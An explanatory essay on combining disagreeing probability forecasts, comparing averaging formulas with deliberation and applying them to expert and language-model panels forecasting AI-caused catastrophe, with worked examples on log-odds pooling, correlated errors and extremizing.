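# Averaging forecasts versus exchanging reasons when forecasters disagree

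## Two ways to combine forecasts that disagree

Forecast aggregation means turning several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. Central banks similarly combine predictions of inflation, and financial websites combine predictions of company earnings. They usually take a mean or a median, as Satopää notes in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017). This is mechanical averaging. A fixed formula combines the stated numbers, and the forecasters never need to meet. The slower alternative is deliberation, in which forecasters see each other's reasons or evidence before giving their final numbers.

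Suppose five panelists put the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is about 17%, and the median, the middle answer, is 5%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention may want a single figure. It may also want to know why one panelist's number is 600 times another's, which it can't work out from the five numbers alone.

It is reasonable to want a figure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation. That calculation requires a number, and a statement like "some experts are worried" doesn't provide one. The economist Ezra Karger gives another reason in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.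 Surveys have recorded professional forecasts of inflation and growth since the 1960s, and Karger wants a similar record for existential risk so that people can later see how beliefs changed.

Such figures are now part of public debate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed this alongside figures of 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported a figure of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

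It would be easy to average these, and the result would mean very little. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which is not the same as extinction. Hubinger's figure has a ten-year deadline, and the others came without one. Some people who talk about "doom" mean that everyone dies, Scribner observes, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Before anyone can combine forecasts, the forecasters have to be answering the same question. (Hinton, for his part, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess.)

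Combined forecasts also reach the public. In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a "one-in-five chance" that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. The figure came from a panel of 272 experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the researchers surveyed them using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates in rounds and receive feedback on the group's answers between rounds. Someone who reads only the headline can't tell how much the experts disagreed or what changed their estimates.

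### Probabilities, odds and evidence

A forecaster's probability, or credence, is how likely they think an event is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A probability of 0.1 means one chance in ten. It depends on what the forecaster knows, so two forecasters can give the same event different probabilities without either making a mistake.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives a toy example that can illustrate most of the other terms. A basket holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters must estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one.

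Before any flip, the sensible answer is 1/2. This is the *prior*, the probability a person holds before considering the evidence in question. The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 1/2 corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 0.1 to odds of 1/9.

Now the coin comes up heads. A two-headed coin does this every time and a fair coin half the time, so the evidence is twice as probable if the coin is two-headed as if it is fair. This number, 2, is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule for updating on evidence is then a single multiplication:

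new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1 × 2 = 2

Odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 2/3, since p = odds/(1 + odds).

*Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. They let us add independent pieces of evidence instead of multiplying. The prior of 1/2 has log-odds of 0, one heads adds about 0.69, and a second heads from a new flip adds another 0.69. The total, about 1.39, corresponds to odds of 4, or a probability of 4/5.

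The odds scale also shows more clearly how far apart two forecasters are when the probabilities are small. Getting from 1% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. On the imaginary panel, the odds for 0.1% and 60% differ by a factor of about 1,500. Those two panelists either saw very different evidence, interpreted it very differently, or started from very different priors.

The coins also show that the right combined forecast depends on whether the forecasters have the same evidence. Suppose both forecasters saw heads, and both say 2/3. If they watched the same flip, they have *shared evidence*, which several forecasters already hold and have used, and the right combined answer is still 2/3. If each watched a different flip of the same coin, each has *private evidence*, which only one forecaster holds, and the right combined answer is 4/5. The individual forecasts are the same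 in both cases. Satopää and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the better answer without assuming something about how the forecasters' information overlaps.

Forecasters' evidence is rarely all shared or all private. Two forecasters may know something that a third does not. Two people can also hear the same campaign speech and come away with different probabilities because one attends to what the candidate says and the other to how the crowd reacts. Satopää and colleagues count only the information a forecaster uses, so by their definition the two listeners have different evidence.

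The last term, the *Brier score*, measures accuracy. It is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

### What goes in and what comes out

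Mechanical averaging uses a formula to combine the forecasters' numbers into one. In statistics this is called mathematical aggregation, and *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a survey of ways to get usable probabilities out of experts, calls the formula a "pooling rule". In deliberation, forecasters exchange reasons and evidence and then revise their numbers. This is a little broader than what the survey calls "behavioural aggregation", in which experts discuss what they know and settle on a consensus, because forecasters can read each other's reasons and still give separate final answers.

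In the coin example, averaging the two forecasts of 2/3 gives 2/3, whichever flips the forecasters saw. If they can talk and one says she saw the first flip while the other says he saw the second, both move to 4/5.

Satopää gives a more realistic version. One doctor looks only at a patient's MRI scan and gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient is healthy. Another looks only at a blood test and also says 0.9. Someone who saw both results would be more confident than either doctor, yet every kind of mean gives 0.9. How much more confident depends on the prior, which is also missing from the two numbers. If the tests are independent given the patient's true state, and both doctors started from 0.5, the combined probability is about 0.99. If they instead started from 0.8, because most patients of this kind are healthy, each learned less from the test, and the combined probability is about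 0.95.

Satopää and colleagues distinguish two targets. The "oracular" forecast is the best one possible given all the forecasters' evidence, and the "revealed" forecast is the best one possible given only their stated probabilities. A formula can at most reach the revealed forecast. Deliberation could in principle reach the oracular one, but only if people share what they know and the others weigh it correctly, which is hard to do in a meeting. Exchanging probabilities alone can also convey more than one might expect if people keep revising them in response to each other. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal reasoners with the same prior cannot disagree once their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

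Most of what a numerical forecast of AI risk leaves out is argument. Gowers describes the debate as layers, with newcomers' objections at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and then the replies to those replies. Gowers admits to having argued from the bottom layer until recently. A 1% forecast counts the same in an average whether the forecaster has never encountered the standard replies or has worked through them and found them unconvincing.

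Written reasons can show what forecasters disagree about, which median forecasts can't. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting studies on long-run risks, surveyed a panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. According to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 10% probability by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. In their explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters along the way would frighten governments into acting before the toll got that high, which is a question people can look for evidence on.

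### Using both

Forecasters can combine the two procedures by giving numbers, exchanging reasons and giving numbers again, after which somebody averages the final round. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) covers procedures of this kind, with several rounds of judgement and a formula at the end. Experts do not always reach a consensus through discussion, and may only narrow many opinions down to a few. In that case, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), analysts must either use the remaining opinions separately or combine them some other way, for instance mathematically.

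Whether discussion is practical depends partly on how far apart people's opinions are at the start. Designers of clinical trials often ask physicians for probabilities when data are scarce. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of this practice, describes discussion as especially useful when the experts come from different specialisms, because they can consider one another's perspectives without anyone having to assign weights to them. But the review also reports a worry that for rare diseases, where each physician has seen few patients, and perhaps quite different ones, opinions may vary too much for a group to reach a consensus efficiently. Extinction from AI looks more like the rare-disease case, except that forecasters have no past cases to draw on.

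Methods also differ in whose probability they produce. The panel's 17% was not the opinion of anyone on the panel. With a consensus, the experts at least agree on the number. In the Sheffield method, a form of guided discussion, they agree on what an imaginary "rational impartial observer" would believe. *Reconciliation of expert priors* instead treats the experts' answers as data, which the decision maker uses to update their own prior. The result is the decision maker's probability, and the decision maker must judge how much the experts drew on the same sources.

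### What a comparison has to settle

Which procedure works better depends on what information each preserves. Averaging can lose private evidence, as it did with the two doctors, and so can discussion if the person who holds the evidence keeps quiet.

A procedure that preserves information well may also preserve mistakes. Suppose the evidence best supports a forecast of 30%. If two forecasters misjudge it in opposite directions, at 20% and 40%, their average is exactly right. But if both rely on the same faulty report and say 50%, the average is also 50%, and adding a hundred more forecasters who rely on that report won't help. In a discussion, someone may notice that the report is faulty, but someone may also persuade a colleague who had it right to believe the report.

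People usually defend averaging by assuming that forecasters all measure one true probability, each with their own random error. Satopää and colleagues find this implausible, because it would mean that the forecasters are all trying to apply the same procedure to the same data and making many small slips. They think differences in information often matter more. On a question like AI extinction, forecasts probably differ because of random error, information and priors, and we can't tell from the spread of the forecasts how much each contributes.

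Then somebody has to check which final number was more accurate, and here forecasts of extinction are in serious trouble.

### Checking a forecast of something that happens once

A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year, so we can easily check whether it rains on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 are harder to check because they concern a single event decades away, and nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

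Even humanity's survival would be little evidence of which forecaster was more accurate. If humanity is still here in 2101, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who gave it 10% gets 0.01. Both are close to the best possible score of zero, which would go to someone who said 0% without thinking about it. Telling the two careful forecasters apart with any confidence would take roughly a hundred comparable cases, in which one would expect about one disaster and the other about ten.

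The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting testable by insisting on a precise measure and a deadline. Harford points out in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that waiting for the deadline is not a fully satisfactory way to test a forecast that everybody will die. Tetlock also recognized this problem, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes two substitutes for the missing outcome.

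One approach is to ask about early warning signs, which are events that resolve soon and should go along with the distant outcome. One example is a scenario in which AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040. Experts nominated three early signs for it in 2015. Ideally, each sign correlates strongly with the distant outcome and only weakly with the other signs, so that each adds new information. Questions about the signs have real answers, but people can dispute their relevance, and a forecaster may predict the signs well while being wrong about what they lead to.

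The other stand-in is reciprocal scoring. The organizers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. Feedback then takes days instead of decades. The weakness is that both teams score well if they make the same mistake, because each still predicts the other's answer correctly. Karger and colleagues call this method a "silver standard" and would trust it only where statistical evidence shows it is useful, for example by helping to predict observable outcomes.

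Smaller disasters offer another partial check. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses at several scales, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of humanity. Future events will probably provide some evidence about the lower end of that range. Whether that evidence applies to the upper end depends on whether large AI disasters are bigger versions of small ones, which the forecasters also disagree about.

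A similar long-run test is already under way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of June to October 2022 brought together specialists and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Besides questions about catastrophe, it asked them dozens of shorter-run questions, some of which resolve by 2030. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the organizers plan to use those questions to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold systematically different views about long-run existential risk. If they do, that would be a reason to favor their long-run forecasts, though it would still require assuming that accuracy over eight years carries over to eighty.

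## How averaging formulas turn many probabilities into one

Forecasts can be averaged in several ways, and the choice matters a lot for small probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a skeptical group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and a concerned group put it at 20%. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is about 10.1%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 1.7%. If the two groups are the same size, the median could be anything between 0.12% and 20%.

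### Three formulas

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (0.12% + 20%) / 2 = 10.06%

Statisticians call averaging forecasters' probabilities the *linear pool*. In its general form, each forecaster has a fixed weight, and the weights add up to 1. More competent forecasters can get larger weights. The linear pool is the most common way to combine probabilistic forecasts, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011).

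The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the odds and takes the nth root:

odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n) = √(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173

Odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of 1.7%. Averaging the log-odds, −6.72 and −1.39, gives about −4.06, which is again 1.7%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define the formula in a way that also covers questions with more than two outcomes. For each outcome, they take the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities, then rescale the results to sum to 1. In the example, the geometric means are 1.55% for catastrophe and 89.4% for no catastrophe. They sum to 90.9%, and 1.55/90.9 is 1.7%.

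The arithmetic mean, 10.06%, is halfway between the two probabilities, while the geometric mean of odds, 1.7%, is halfway between them on a log-odds scale. To reach 1.7%, the skeptic and the concerned forecaster would each need evidence that shifts their odds by a factor of about 14, in opposite directions. To reach 10.06%, the skeptic would need much stronger evidence than the concerned forecaster, enough to shift their odds by a factor of 93 rather than 2.2.

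An answer of 10.06% is still right for someone who thinks that exactly one of the two forecasters is right and has no idea which. The logarithmic pool makes more sense for someone who thinks both have misread the same evidence, by similar factors in opposite directions.

Extreme answers also affect the formulas very differently. Suppose the skeptic lowers their forecast a hundredfold, from 0.12% to 0.0012%. The arithmetic mean falls only from 10.06% to 10.0006%, while the logarithmic pool falls tenfold, to 0.17%. If the skeptic says zero, the logarithmic pool is zero too, even if the other forecaster says 99%. If one says 0% and the other 100%, the logarithmic pool is undefined, so Dietrich and List allow only forecasters who give every outcome some chance.

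The logarithmic pool is risky when people choose tiny numbers carelessly. Lowering one forecast from 0.12% to 0.0012% changes the pooled odds by about the same factor as lowering it from 50% to 1%, and most people understand the second change much better. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since for rare events it depends mostly on the highest answers. If one forecaster stays at 0.12% and the concerned forecaster goes from 20% to 90%, the mean rises to 45%, while the logarithmic pool reaches only 9.4%. For moderate forecasts the choice hardly matters. Forecasts of 30% and 50% give 40% with the arithmetic mean and 39.6% with the logarithmic pool.

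The median barely depends on the extremes. If the most worried member of the imaginary panel of five went from 60% to 99%, the median would stay at 5%, while the arithmetic mean would rise from 17% to 25% and the logarithmic pool from 4.4% to 9.6%.

This stability disappears when a group splits into two equal camps. Suppose ten people say 0.12% and ten say 20%. A median is any number with at least half of the answers at or below it and at least half at or above it, so 0.5%, 3% and 15% all qualify. The usual convention is to take the midpoint of the two middle answers, which gives 10.06%. Taking the midpoint in log-odds is just as defensible and gives 1.7%. An eleventh skeptic would lower the median to 0.12%, while an eleventh worried person would raise it to 20%, so the result depends mostly on whom the organizers invited.

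### Why averaging helps at all

There is a simple mathematical reason to average. For forecasts p₁ to pₙ with arithmetic mean m, and an outcome y that is 1 or 0:

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The left side is the squared error of the mean. The first term on the right is the forecasters' average squared error, and the second is the variance of their forecasts, which measures their spread. The equation follows from writing each person's error as (pᵢ − m) + (m − y), squaring it, and averaging over everyone. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

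Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.447. The mean forecast is 0.4, and the squared distances of the three forecasts from it are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.087. Subtracting the second average from the first gives 0.36, which equals the squared error of the mean forecast, (0.4 − 1)².

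Variance can't be negative, so the mean's score is never worse than the forecasters' average score. It can be worse than the best forecaster's score, as it is here for the person who said 0.8. On a single yes-or-no question, the mean can never beat every forecaster, because the outcome is at one end of the scale and at least one forecast is as close to that end as the mean is. Over several questions it can, if different people are closest on different ones. Suppose one forecaster says 0.9 and another 0.5, they swap numbers on the next question, and both events happen. Each gets a Brier score of 0.13, while their mean of 0.7 scores 0.09.

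Whether an existential catastrophe happens by 2100 is a single question. If none happens, the skeptic's squared error is 0.0000014, the concerned forecaster's is 0.04, and that of their mean forecast is about 0.01. The mean forecast's error is half the average of the two forecasters' errors, but still about 7,000 times the skeptic's.

The identity also holds if y is the probability that the evidence best supports, instead of the eventual outcome. The mean can then beat both camps on a single question, and it does if the evidence supports a probability between about 5% and 15%. But the same algebra works for log-odds. On that scale, the logarithmic pool's 1.7% beats both camps if the evidence supports a probability between about 0.45% and 6.2%. So the identity explains why averaging helps, but it doesn't determine which average to use.

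Adding forecasters indiscriminately can make the combined forecast worse, because bad forecasters can raise the average error by more than they raise the variance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

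### Two properties that pull apart

Statisticians have also tried to choose a formula by listing requirements it should meet. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed this work and classified the proposed solutions. Two of the requirements are especially useful for comparing the linear and logarithmic pools, because each pool meets a different one and fails the other unless a single forecaster gets all the weight.

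One requirement is that when everyone receives the same new evidence, the result should be the same whether the updating happens before or after pooling. Suppose the skeptic and the concerned forecaster both receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of catastrophe. The logarithmic pool gives 14.8% in either order. The linear pool gives 36% if the forecasters first update to 1.2% and 71.4%, but 53% if an organizer first pools their old forecasts to get 10.06% and then updates.

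A pooling formula is *externally Bayesian* if pooling forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, only the logarithmic pool qualifies. In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, Genest, McConway and Schervish then identified all the formulas that qualify. Dietrich and List note that these include variants of the logarithmic pool whose weights depend on the forecasts.

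They warn that if a formula fails the test, someone could change the group's answer by choosing when to disclose evidence. The 53% may not be a mistake, though. Updating the pooled forecast automatically shifts weight to whoever found the evidence less surprising. The concerned forecaster had thought this evidence about 2.8 times as likely as the skeptic had, so the concerned forecaster's weight rises from 50% to 73%. Updating before pooling keeps the weights at 50–50. Someone who thinks good predictions should earn a forecaster more weight may prefer the 53% and attribute the discrepancy to the fixed weights.

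The linear pool meets the other requirement, which Dietrich and List call *eventwise independence*. This means that the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the forecasters gave that event. The logarithmic pool can fail this requirement when "no catastrophe" is split into two outcomes, one where AI surpasses humans safely and one where it never surpasses them. If the skeptic gives these 9.88% and 90%, and the concerned forecaster gives them 70% and 10%, neither has changed their probability of catastrophe, and the linear pool still puts it at 10.06%. But the logarithmic pool's probability of catastrophe rises from 1.7% to 2.7%, because the forecasters now also disagree about the other two outcomes, and rescaling all three makes that disagreement affect the probability of catastrophe.

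An organizer who uses the logarithmic pool can change the headline number by dividing up the question differently. With three or more outcomes, only linear pools are eventwise independent, meaning that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people gave that event, and also keep any forecast that everyone shares. Dietrich and List credit this theorem to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway. Medians don't qualify because they may not sum to 100%. If three people divide their probability among three outcomes as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for every outcome is 30%, for a total of 90%. A linear pool must also give each person the same weight for every event. If an organizer gives biologists extra weight on pandemics and programmers extra weight on AI, the pooled probabilities may not sum to 100%.

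Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of making the best use of evidence. They favor the logarithmic pool when forecasters interpret the same information differently. They recommend multiplying probabilities when forecasters have private information, since an average can't be more extreme than the most extreme forecast. *Support for Geometric Pooling* adds that when forecasters start from a common prior, the logarithmic pool can satisfy a minimal condition for agreeing with Bayesian updating on their stated opinions, in non-trivial cases where linear pooling can't.

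### How two current AI-risk forecasts do it

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey on AI catastrophe was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as a monthly survey of 339 experts, including highly cited AI researchers, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too, and the researchers report their results separately.

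LEAP's headline figures are normally medians. For questions where each person's answers must sum to 100%, the researchers use the arithmetic mean so that the averages also sum to 100%. One such question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the paper at first presented this as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. A predicted vote share is different from a probability, since someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" expects it to lose the vote. Using a different average would not have fixed this mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute has since revised the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

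A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. Across the LEAP questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to differences between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project replaces the experts with language models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that combines forecasts from four of the most capable models, which at its launch in September were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The combined forecast is the unweighted median of their probabilities.

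Both projects ask about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least roughly a tenth of humanity, though the wording differs slightly:

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models, September 10, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

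AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times LEAP's, but both are medians, so the formula doesn't explain the difference. The formula also doesn't matter much within AIRO, where the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If AIRO's 6% median is the usual midpoint of the two middle forecasts, those two add up to 12%, so the arithmetic mean of all four would be 5.25% and the logarithmic pool about 4.5%. The formulas give similar results because no model's forecast was anywhere near as low as 0.12%.

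The institute argues that the models should be taken seriously because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark. That result is good evidence of accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough to score, but weaker evidence of accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100. The four models in the ensemble may well share errors, since OpenAI and Anthropic each built two of them and all four can search the same web.

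## How shared evidence distorts an average

People and language models that search the same web will often base their forecasts on the same articles. Averaging their forecasts keeps the full weight of this shared evidence but removes most of the weight of evidence that only one forecaster has. This is easiest to see in log-odds, where independent pieces of evidence are added together.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

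Suppose n forecasters start from the same prior and have all seen the same shared evidence. Each has also seen one private item. Forecaster i's log-odds are then

log-oddsᵢ = prior + shared + privateᵢ

where "prior" means the prior's log-odds and the other two terms are logarithms of likelihood ratios. Somebody who had seen everything would count each item once:

full pooling = prior + shared + (private₁ + … + privateₙ)

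Averaging the forecasters' log-odds gives something else:

average = prior + shared + (private₁ + … + privateₙ)/n

Averaging n forecasts gives the prior and the shared evidence their full weight, but gives each private item of evidence only 1/n of the weight it should have. With ten forecasters, a private item that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 1.26.

It is tempting to fix this by treating every forecast as an independent report. One starts from the prior and adds the full distance that each forecaster has moved from it:

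independent reports = prior + n × shared + (private₁ + … + privateₙ)

Now the private items have the right weight, but the shared evidence counts n times.

Suppose three analysts are forecasting whether a bill will pass. One in five bills of this kind passes, so the prior odds are 1:4. All three read a newspaper story that is twice as likely to appear if the bill is going to pass, which moves each of them to odds of 1:2, or 33%. Then each analyst talks to a different legislator and learns something independent, also with a likelihood ratio of 2. All three now say 50%.

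| Method | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 | 50% |
| Full pooling | 1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 80% |
| Treating the reports as independent | 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |

A median or a logarithmic pool would also give 50%.

But 50% is the right answer if all three analysts talked to the same legislator and heard the same thing. If only two of them did, the right answer is 67%. The right answer can also be below 50%. Suppose that four in five bills of this kind pass, and that the newspaper story and the three legislators were all discouraging, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Each analyst again says 50%, but full pooling gives 20%. As with the coin flips, the stated forecasts are the same in every case, so a reader can't tell from them which answer is right.

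The private terms may also be mistakes instead of evidence, and we want to shrink mistakes. Dividing by n shrinks both mistakes and useful private evidence.

Adding log-odds also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent once we know whether the bill will pass. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an extreme example where this fails, which we can adapt to the bill. Suppose the bill passes if exactly one of two party leaders supports it and fails otherwise. Each leader is independently equally likely to support or oppose it, and each of two analysts knows one leader's position. Both analysts will always forecast 50%, so no method of combining their forecasts can recover the outcome, even though they could work it out with certainty by sharing what they know.

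### How many forecasters a panel is worth

Forecasters who share evidence also share errors, as the three analysts would if the newspaper story were false. Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always make the same error.

Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With m forecasters whose errors are independent, it would be σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the panel is worth:

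m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. At ρ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2n/(n + 1), which is less than 2 however many forecasters there are. For any positive ρ, its value never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
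| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.98 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the errors of the 339 experts on the LEAP panel had a correlation of 0.5, the panel would provide as much information as 1.99 independent experts. Nobody knows the real correlation, because nobody can yet check the panel's forecasts for 2050 or 2100. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the information added by another correlated expert as "usually very little".

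Forecasters' errors can easily have a correlation of 0.5. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) splits each forecaster's error into a part that comes from shared evidence and an independent part that comes from private evidence. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. So if shared evidence accounts for half of everyone's error variance, the correlation is 0.5, and the average of even thousands of forecasts is less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

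Experts' forecasts tend to be highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated its yearly advertising pages. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. With ρ = 0.6, the thirteen people at *Time* would count as 1.6 independent forecasters. That figure is probably too low, because these are correlations between forecasts and the formula needs correlations between errors. Two excellent sports forecasters will mostly agree because both are mostly right, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

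*On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds that adding professional economic forecasters to an average improves its accuracy, but the gains diminish sharply. This is partly because the forecasters' errors are not independent.

This affects whom an organizer should invite. Broomell and Budescu discuss a formula by the psychologist Robin Hogarth for the accuracy of a group's average, measured by its correlation with the truth. Suppose one forecaster's accuracy is 0.6. Adding an equally accurate colleague whose forecasts correlate at 0.9 with the first forecaster's raises the accuracy of the average to only 0.62. Adding a weaker forecaster, with an accuracy of 0.5 but forecasts that correlate at only 0.3 with the first forecaster's, raises it to 0.68.

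### Language models often make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from competing companies make different mistakes. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question has three wrong options, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

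Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

These percentages are agreement rates, so they can't be used as values of ρ in Clemen and Winkler's formula. Li and colleagues mistakenly call the 60% a correlation. But Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured the correlations between the models' errors, treating their own ratings as correct. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Four such models would be worth 1.4 independent ones. This estimate may be too pessimistic,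 because whenever the human rating is wrong, both models appear to make the same error.

Neither test involved forecasting, and the models are now old. Still, the finding that better models make more similar mistakes is a concern for a project like AIRO, which chooses the best models.

Giving models different evidence may help more than choosing different models. Li and colleagues gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini up to 30 documents on each of 375 prediction-market questions. Each copy received the same half of the documents, plus a private share of the rest. After the copies exchanged reasons, their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.178, 12–18% better than the strongest competing methods. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all the copies received the same documents.

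### Extremizing

Averages are often too cautious because they give private evidence too little weight. The usual correction is *extremizing*, which moves a combined forecast toward 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. A common version raises the combined odds to a power greater than 1, or equivalently multiplies the log-odds by that number. With a power of 2, a forecast of 80% becomes 94%, and 20% becomes 6%.

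Baron and colleagues (2014) give two justifications in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. The first is that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean toward 50%, because someone who should say 98% can err by 20 points downward but by only 2 points upward. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the mean of log-odds. The second is that forecasters give less extreme probabilities because they know how much information they individually lack. The group as a whole lacks less information, but the mean, the median and the mean of log-odds all still reflect each individual's caution.

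Extremizing has worked well in practice. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a version with one adjustable parameter, using data from over 1,300 experts. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that extremizing improves averaged forecasts of international events (cited in Satopää 2014).

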